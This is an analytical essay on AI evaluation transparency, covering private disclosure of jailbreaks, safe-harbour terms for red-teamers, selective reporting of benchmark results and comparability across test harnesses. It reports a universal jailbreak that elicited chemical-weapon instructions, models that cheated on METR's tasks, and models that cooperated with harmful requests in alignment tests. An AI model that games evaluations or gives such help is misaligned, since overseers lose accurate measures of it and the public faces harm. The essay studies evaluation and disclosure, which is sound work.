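Reporting flaws privately works for AI models too, but the flaws are harder to fix than those in ordinary software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify precisely. A developer might block every prompt in a report and still leave the model open to reworded versions of them. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't fix their copies.

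Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, a "repaired" model is one on which known attacks mostly fail, and the researcher and the developer may well disagree about whether that is good enough.

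This makes it hard to know when the researcher should publish. Waiting for a complete repair could mean waiting forever, but publishing after 90 days could give attackers a method that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, and let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable period. This seems about right, because customers need to know that the safeguards failed and how long the developer took to respond, but very few need the prompt.

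Testers who find a flaw may also not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test software for security flaws, raised this problem at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). If other companies use a model through an API, a flaw in it affects all of their products as well as the developer's. Different developers' models often share weaknesses too. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A developer that announces its repair early may alert attackers to the same weakness in other developers' models.

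In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed infrastructure and good practices for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. They defined a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have harmed anyone yet.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and built a new one. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. In the new system, researchers state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they are told to report to the appropriate authorities instead.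 They fill in at least six fields and choose who should receive the report. If they choose CERT/CC, its experts review the report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it leads to more reports or better coordination. The system would clearly make notifying everyone easier, but a developer can still ignore an excellent report.

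### Testing public models without permission

Many people who find flaws have no testing or confidentiality agreement with the developer, but they have had to accept its terms of service to use the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited much of this research, including jailbreaking, and allowed the companies to close researchers' accounts or sue them. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Most of this evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers, so it is a poor guide to how often suspensions happen.

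The 2024 paper proposes a safe harbour in two parts. In the legal part, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. In the technical part, it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, with a transparent appeal if it suspends one by mistake. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith.

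One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The legal promise deals with this fairly well because it depends on what people did rather than who they say they are, and a court can examine their conduct later. Decisions about accounts are harder because the developer has to make them while the suspicious activity is happening. The paper suggests letting universities and other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance. The safe harbour would not protect anyone from criminal charges.

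More than 200 researchers signed an open letter in support. ReadWrite quotes one advocate, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, as saying that the only way to have an impact was through "gotcha" moments that caught a company unprepared.

Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope somewhat ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer with comprehensive protections. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies in the wider industry and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

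In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. The announcement doesn't name any adopters.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

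Researchers must be accepted into the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing such an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions, but it is close to normal practice in software.

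### When "security" covers embarrassment

The argument that a finding is too dangerous to publish is easy to abuse, because outsiders can't inspect the finding. Anthropic's weapons-related testing programme forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Danger can't justify keeping all of this secret. An email in which a developer disputes the severity of a finding, for example, is unlikely to help an attacker. A jailbreak that Anthropic has blocked might still work on another company's model. That is a good reason not to publish it, but an even better reason to tell the other company, which the agreements don't clearly allow.

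Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened its cyber programme because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5, and not because cyber jailbreaks are less serious. A more charitable explanation is that companies can often repair the software that a leaked cyberattack exploits, while instructions for a weapon stay dangerous for years. This could justify keeping weapons prompts secret for longer, but not hiding how many jailbreaks researchers had reported or how long the developer took to fix them.

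Developers have reasons to hide such figures. They grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often against rules that researchers can't see, and they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. A written record of a risk might also help someone sue them for negligence. Both critics have a stake in better terms, because they look for jailbreaks or lead an organisation that does, but the incentives they describe are real.

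One way to test a claim that a finding is hazardous is to imagine the opposite result. If a developer would announce that its model refused 99% of high-risk prompts, then a refusal rate isn't dangerous information in itself, and the developer needs another reason to suppress a rate of 66%. One possible reason is the Frontier Model Forum's advice against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models. But attackers can test several public models themselves, and customers need to know which safeguards are weak. SecureBio published its 66% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker of leading models' refusals. It seems reasonable to delay publication briefly while the developer improves its safeguards, but not to withhold the results permanently.

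Distinguishing between reasons for secrecy also helps. The Forum's brief cites misuse, attention hazards and "proprietary concerns" together as reasons to withhold training data. If a report describes removed material only as "sensitive", readers can't tell whether the removal protects the public or the company.

### What readers can ask for

Readers can reasonably demand an explanation of what a report leaves out, though not the dangerous material itself. If an evaluator removes two pages about how it got past a safety filter, it could state in the report that the pages describe an unrepaired weakness in enough detail for readers to reproduce it, that a named government institute has read the full text and agrees with the removal, and that a general description will follow by 1 March. An attacker would learn little from this except that a weakness exists. If revealing even that is too dangerous,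 the evaluator can add the explanation after the repair.

A report should give a category and reason for each omission, because a general notice about "security" could cover anything. A second party, preferably one that doesn't depend on the developer for money or access, should read the full text and say whether it supports the published conclusion and whether each removal was justified. This goes further than the redaction statement in AEF-1, which comes from the evaluator alone. Readers can check the non-hazardous parts of a report for other gaps with a checklist such as STREAM, a reporting standard described in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

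Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks it receives for each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. These figures would reveal almost nothing about how to carry out an attack. A developer could keep every prompt secret but would still have to explain why its fixes took six months if a competitor's took two weeks.

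## What selective publication does to the evidence

A report can mislead readers even when every figure in it is correct, if someone chose which results to publish after seeing a larger set. A developer may test several versions of a model and report only the best one, run many tests on one version and leave out the disappointing results, or see the results and publish nothing. These choices distort the public evidence in different ways, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

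### Picking the best of several versions

Suppose a developer has 10 versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,200 on some test. The measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds fall between 1,190 and 1,210. If the developer published the score of a version picked at random, it would be right on average. If it publishes the highest of the 10, the expected score is about 1,215. With 25 versions it is about 1,220 and with 50 about 1,222, so most of the inflation comes from the first few versions. The inflation is also proportional to the standard deviation, so using four times as many questions would halve both.

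In practice, some versions are better than others. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest measured score among 10 versions will be about 22 points above the typical version's score. Half of this gap is real and half is luck, so the developer has picked a better model but should expect it to score about 11 points lower on a retest.

On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer the lowest score. Publishing only that score makes the model look safer than it is.

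### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. A 15-point lead means winning roughly 52% of votes against the other model, and a 100-point lead means winning roughly 64%. Truong and colleagues rate the Arena's protection of its test content as medium to high because users keep supplying new prompts. New prompts make memorising questions less useful, but they don't prevent selective publication of results.

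The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each rating comes from an unbiased sample of a model's results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing violated this assumption, because some companies could test several unreleased variants and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers collected random Arena battles from January to March 2025 and counted the private models they could trace to each company. Meta had 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none. According to the abstract of the conference version, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

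The researchers estimated the effect with a simulation and two small experiments. The simulation does not give a convincing estimate of the effect's size. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants and another at about 50 points for 20, although more variants should produce a larger gain. By the arithmetic above, the first figure implies a standard deviation in scores of about 65 points and the second about 27.

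In the first experiment, the researchers submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. In the second, the researchers submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both looked like good candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

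LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the variance in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. It also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, and that private testing does this.

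LMArena is right about the simulation, but the overlapping intervals don't refute the criticism. A 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% confidence intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points. Picking the best of 10 identical copies would then add about 17 points. LMArena's estimate assumes more votes and therefore less noise. The likely inflation is well below 100 points, but the Aya-Vision results suggest that even 17 points can move a model past several competitors.

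The two sides also disagree about who could test several variants privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes this as an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the company that submitted variants for the researchers' experiments. These accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because a policy can be public without every competitor realising how useful it is.

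Private testing also gives developers more of the users' prompts. In the researchers' own tests, going from one variant to three increased the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The most useful part of LMArena's reply is its remedy, which relies on votes that arrive after a company has chosen its model and so aren't affected by the choice. If the chosen variant's score is 15 points too high after 2,000 private votes, 2,000 fresh votes will cut the expected error to about 7 or 8 points if LMArena pools them with the old ones, or to zero if it counts only the fresh ones. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published in September, a model that a company tested before release keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough fresh votes. But the policy still lets companies withdraw variants and receive their results privately, and it doesn't commit LMArena to telling readers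 how many variants a company tried.

### Choosing which tests to report

A developer can do something similar with a single version of its model. Suppose the model is as good as a competitor's on average, but its lead or deficit varies across 20 tests with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the five results that compare best with the competitor's, the model will appear to be about 6 points ahead, even if every score is accurate.

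This kind of selection is more worrying in a safety evaluation. If a test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time and the developer runs three such tests independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one will miss the danger. The developer could then report only that test and truthfully say that the model passed it.

Readers can correct for selective reporting if they know how many tests there were. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman with several pieces of information about a product and a buyer who can absorb only some of them. The salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and concludes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. If a developer reports 5 tests out of 20 and the lowest reported score is 80%, a reader who reasons this way assumes that the model scored at most 80% on each of the other 15, provided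 the tests are about equally hard.

But the buyer in this model knows that there were 20 pieces of information. Milgrom mentions the case in which the number varies and nobody can verify it, but doesn't explore it. A system card is closer to that case, because the reader can count the published tests but usually not the ones that the developer ran and left out. Developers also have many innocent reasons to leave tests out, since some break and others turn out not to measure anything well.

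### Why hiding bad results shouldn't work

In theory, a developer gains nothing by withholding a bad result, because customers will notice the omission and assume the worst. Milgrom made this argument in the same paper, as did Grossman (1981) in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

Suppose developers' safety scores run evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, and customers assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, customers assume 50, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. The silent ones now score between 0 and 50 and average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average falls to 12.5, then to about 6. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

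The same reasoning applies to vague claims. Grossman gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. A seller who truthfully promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Similarly, a reader should take a claim that a model refuses "at least 90%" of dangerous requests to mean 90%.

The argument depends on four assumptions, and AI evaluations meet them only partly:

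- The results exist, and customers know it. This is often untrue of a confidential evaluation.
- Customers can verify the results. Grossman assumes that a buyer can check the seller's statement at no cost after the sale. An outsider can sometimes repeat a test on a released model, but can't recreate what an evaluator saw inside the company.
- Publishing costs nothing. If it costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, for example by revealing hidden test items or a trade secret, developers scoring below 20 will stay silent. A developer with exactly 20 is left with 10 if it publishes, and the silent developers also average 10.
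- Customers understand what silence implies. Someone who buys a chatbot subscription probably doesn't wonder why the system card lacks a particular test.

In both papers, the buyer who interprets a seller's silence is also the one who ends up with the poor product. But if an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it, so customers may care much less about a missing safety result than about a missing price or coding score. Governments and insurers might have stronger reasons to treat a missing safety result as a bad sign.

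Even in ordinary markets, sellers often don't disclose the quality of what they sell. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats why unravelling doesn't lead them to disclose as one of the main theoretical issues in the field.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price but not affect its future earnings. Trade secrecy can't explain this. One answer is that managers can keep quiet because outsiders don't know whether they have any information. Applied to sellers, the result is that those with bad news keep quiet and pass for sellers who know nothing, as Asseyer and Weksler (2024) summarise it in *Certification Design with Common Values*.

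In the example with scores from 0 to 100, let q be the fraction of developers with no result, and suppose that their models are otherwise typical, with an average quality of 50. Developers with a result below some threshold t will hide it, and their scores average t/2. Customers value a silent developer at the average of both groups. A developer that scores exactly t is indifferent between publishing and silence, so

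t = [50q + (1 − q)(t/100)(t/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(t/100)]

which gives t = 100·√q/(1 + √q).

If q, the share of developers with no result, is 25%, the threshold for publishing is 33. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result, and their models would score 50 on average. Another 25, a third of the remaining 75, hide scores that average about 17. The average for all 50 silent developers is about 33, so a developer with a score of 30 is better off not publishing it.

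| Developers with no result (q) | Tested developers stay silent below | Silent developers, as a share of all | Silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | None |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |

Even when only 1 in 100 developers has no result to publish, another 9 in 100 can withhold bad results and pass for developers with none. As more developers lack results, more of the others hide bad ones, but silence becomes weaker evidence against any one developer. A test that sometimes fails to give a clear answer can have the same effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates how a seller who knows that the product is poor can stay silent and pass for one with inconclusive findings.

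This model fits confidential AI evaluations much better than full unravelling. Outsiders rarely know that an evaluation has started, and a developer may have no result because nobody tested its AI model, the testing window was too short or the software broke. The scale from 0 to 100 is artificial, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the numbers.

For example, METR let companies leave the Frontier Risk Report exercise silently. Suppose readers think that half of the leading developers never took part. According to the last row of the table, a company that did take part would leave if its private report was worth less than 41 out of 100. Readers couldn't be confident that an absent company had a bad report, since 71% of the absent companies would never have taken part. Nobody outside the exercise can tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Quite possibly none did,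 particularly because METR avoided comparing the companies and allowed redactions, which gave a weak company less to fear from staying. But these concessions also made the report less informative.

### Certifiers that reveal very little

Evaluators, like developers, may have reasons to reveal little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found an extreme case in a class of markets where a monopoly certifier (an organisation that judges quality for buyers) does best by revealing only whether a product exceeds some minimal standard. The certifier can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

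Suppose quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100 and sellers pay for certificates. If the certificate shows the exact quality and buyers judge uncertified products by their average, the certifier's most profitable fee is 25. Only sellers above 50 will pay it, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market. Now suppose the certifier gives every product the same certificate. A certified product is then worth 50 to buyers, the average of all products. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, every seller will pay up to 50 to avoid being the only one without a certificate. The certifier can then earn 50 per seller, four times as much as before, even though buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificates.

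The example depends on rather special conditions. There is only one certifier, and the seller pays it. The seller knows the product's quality but has no other way to prove it. Buyers must notice which sellers lack a certificate and be suspicious of them, and the certifier must be able to commit to its policy. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Most of these conditions don't hold for leading AI developers and their evaluators. Developers can choose between several evaluators and publish their own tests. They often bring in evaluators because they don't know everything a model can do. METR isn't trying to maximise fees. Lizzeri's model is therefore a poor guide to what METR or SecureBio will publish. It is more useful as a warning about a possible future in which most developers carry a badge such as "independently evaluated" that every applicant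 gets. Pass/fail certifiers in other industries, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*.

Asseyer and Weksler's model may be closer to the present situation, because the seller doesn't know the product's quality before the test. Buyers can't see who bought a test, and a seller who gets a bad result can hide it. The certifier earns the most by offering a precise test at a fee that only some sellers pay. A seller with a bad result can then pass for an untested one, which makes the test worth more to sellers. Dye assumes that some sellers have no result, whereas in this model the certifier's pricing leads to that outcome. This holds only if testing costs something and the product's quality affects its value to the seller as well as the buyer.

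A regulator that wants buyers to know as much as possible may prefer a less precise test. If the test groups the worst products together and gives exact results only for better ones, more sellers will take it and publish their results. Asseyer and Weksler point out that only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, which uses a scale of around 20 steps, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. This partly supports METR's concessions, since the public may learn more from a bland report on four companies than from a detailed report on one.

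Competition between evaluators can also discourage them from publishing failures. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies sellers who can try a second certifier after the first rejects them. The sellers prefer certifiers that keep rejections secret. For instance, a company that disliked a proposed credit rating could pay the rating agency a "break-up fee", and the agency might never publish the rating. In 2009, the College Board started letting students choose which SAT scores to send to colleges. Critics suspected that the Board feared losing business to the rival ACT, which already allowed this. AI developers choose their evaluators as well, so they could deny access to an evaluator that insists on publishing every failure and give it to one that doesn't.

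### Registering an evaluation before anyone knows the result

The remedies work by making public some of the choices that selection depends on.

Advance registration means recording the plan before testing starts. An entry might state that an evaluator will run three named tests on one model between 1 and 20 March, with five runs per task and a stated scoring rule, and that it will treat a score above 60% as a warning. If the report covers only two tests, readers can ask about the third. UK AISI's preregistered plans are similar, but a public register would let anyone compare the plan with the report. The entry doesn't need to include any test questions. If even the names of the tests are sensitive, the evaluator could give the entry to a third party and publish it with the report.

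A developer could still test 20 versions internally and register only the best one. Registration therefore has to cover the developer's own tests if they support a public claim, or at least require the developer to state how many versions it tested.

Announcing that an engagement has begun makes it harder for a developer to hide a poor result by publishing nothing. The announcement reveals less than a full registration because it needs to name only the two parties and the general subject. In Dye's model, it leaves fewer innocent explanations for silence. If 25% of developers have no result, those with results below 33 can withhold them. If customers know who has started an evaluation, and only 4% of evaluations collapse for innocent reasons, the threshold among those developers falls to 17. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, supports this in a more complicated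 setting, where the threshold for withholding falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a company has received information.

Developers might object that announcing a test would reveal that a new model is coming, which evaluators such as METR now take care to hide. Evaluations on a regular schedule avoid most of this problem, because a review every spring gives no hint of a release date. A developer could also announce a pre-release test on the day it releases the model, before the evaluator's report is ready. But if it cancelled the model, the public would never hear about the test.

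A fixed publication date stops a developer from hiding a result by saying indefinitely that the report is still under review. The embedded pilots at OpenAI offer some of this protection, because the public knows roughly when to expect Apollo's two reports and could notice if they were missing in the summer of 2027. A date is less useful when the developer has an approval right, but readers would still know when to ask whether the developer had used it.

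Reporting every run is the most direct remedy for best-of-many selection. In the opening example, the developer would publish all 10 scores, and readers would see them cluster around 1,200. Even with only the number of versions and the spread of the scores, readers could subtract about 15 points from the best score. Deciding what counts as a run is difficult, because developers test models constantly during training and a list of thousands of automatic checks wouldn't help readers. A sensible rule might cover every run on a version that the developer seriously considered releasing, plus any run whose result it uses in public. Alternatively, the evaluator can test the chosen version once more on fresh questions and publish that score whatever it is. This removes the luck of selection from the published score without revealing anything about the rejected versions.

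Farhi and colleagues find that forcing certifiers to reveal rejections benefits sellers as a group but can leave buyers less informed about quality. Presumably this is because sellers stop trying the demanding test first when everyone will see if they fail. A register might similarly encourage developers to choose easy tests and lenient evaluators. To discourage this, it would need to describe the tests in enough detail for readers to recognise an easy one.

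### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine has tried advance registration on a large scale. Drug companies and researchers used to publish favourable trials more often than unfavourable ones, which made treatments look better than they were. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients in order to publish it. American law later required sponsors of many trials to post the results.

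Registration's clearest achievement is that outsiders can now see that a trial exists even if nobody publishes its results, and can compare a paper with the original plan. There is also some evidence that registration changed the published results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the same American institute. Before 2000, 17 out of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, when researchers had begun registering these trials and declaring the main outcome in advance, only 2 out of 25 did. But other things changed over the same period. For example, existing treatments improved, which made it harder for new ones to show a benefit.

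Registration did much less to make sponsors report results on time. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of the trials within the one-year deadline and for 64% in total. The law allowed large daily fines, but the authorities had not imposed any.

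Registration also failed to stop researchers from changing which outcomes they reported. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans or protocols, in a project called COMPare. Only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The journals had endorsed standards against this but evidently weren't checking whether trials met them.

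An AI register would probably run into the same problems, and some would be worse. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a developer may replace the model halfway through a two-week evaluation. Testers also have to adjust their prompts and tools once they see the model, so a register would have to allow changes that are dated and explained. But AI evaluations take weeks rather than years, and there are few leading developers, so one person could probably check every entry against the published reports, which has never been possible in medicine.

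## Comparing results across models and evaluators

A register would show which tests an evaluator had run, but not whether the results could be compared with another evaluator's. Suppose one evaluator reports that Developer A's model solved 70% of its hacking tasks, and another reports 60% for Developer B's. A reader would need to know that eight things matched before concluding that A's model is better at hacking.

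### What has to match

| Condition | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Model version | One score may come from a checkpoint that the developer never released |
| Safeguards | Refusals can make a capable model look weak |
| Harness | One model may keep its notes and reasoning between steps while the other loses them |
| Tools | A model with web access may simply look up the answer |
| Computing budget | A model with more tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) has longer to find a solution |
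| Number of attempts | A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it about 89% of the time if it gets 10 tries |
| Scoring rule | One evaluator may accept a shortcut that another counts as cheating |
| Task set | Two tests with the same name may use different questions or answer formats |

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

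Changing a test's answer format can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one correct choice. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must select every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests the easier version may have reached its ceiling. A reader relying on OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

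Confidential reports usually name the model and give a headline result, but they are more likely to omit details of the harness, the budget, the number of runs and the tasks, some of which may be sensitive. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, but METR's post doesn't describe what the guide recommends. Secrecy doesn't plausibly excuse every omission. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the system card for GPT-6 Astra didn't give the number of questions in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

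### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely depending on how it treats cheating in the same set of runs. Its usual rule counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

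A reader given only the 11.3-hour figure would have thought the model unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader given only the top figure would have thought the model could complete tasks requiring nearly seven weeks of full-time work with a 50% success rate, and might reasonably have feared that it could automate much of AI research. The middle figure suggests it can do almost two weeks of work, but the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

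METR applies the rule behind the 11.3-hour figure to every model, but the figure isn't necessarily a fair basis for comparison because the rule penalizes models that cheat more. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. When a model cheats on a task, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so a different harness might have produced a different time horizon.

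Two models can be ranked in the wrong order if only one of their estimates has been corrected for cheating. GPT-5.4, an earlier model, had a time horizon of roughly 13 hours before METR's reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating, and about 6 hours afterwards. A reader who compared its uncorrected 13 hours with GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected 11.3 would conclude that the newer model was slightly worse. With the correction applied to both, the newer model's estimate is nearly twice as high.

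### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It measures how efficiently a model learns to play compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction).

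Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so on this test the harness affected the score far more than reasoning effort did.

A reader who saw only the 62.7% score would have concluded that Astra was the best model yet at these games but had much room for improvement, while one who saw only 99.9% would have concluded that the games were no longer a challenge. The comparison that spread was more misleading, because it set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. With the same harness for both models, the improvement was still large, but it was 55 percentage points rather than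 92.

GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have done better with the richer harness too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A different harness can help other developers' models as well. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so comparing that score with Astra's 99.9% would also be unfair.

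ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things, and this seems right. The Standard harness compares models under one minimal set of conditions. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with features its developer designed for it, which is closer to what a customer would get or what a safety evaluator should worry about. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. Readers of a confidential summary with only one score would not have known from it that the other existed.

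Published comparisons can also change after launch. TNW cites a *Fortune* investigation that found five altered figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a competitor, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested requiring companies to explain what changed when they revise a published score.

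### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Anthropic also ran its tests on its own models, but the conditions differed in several ways, so the results are not an ideal basis for comparison.

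*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 played the user in long simulated conversations, many of which tempted the tested model to misbehave, and Claude Opus 4 scored the results. OpenAI's o3 generally did as well as or better than Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests.

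Access limited which models and tests Anthropic could use. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the interface o3-pro needed didn't work well with Anthropic's tools. It also left out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic ran the Claude models without extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before answering, whereas o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. This setting may explain some of the difference between Claude and o3.

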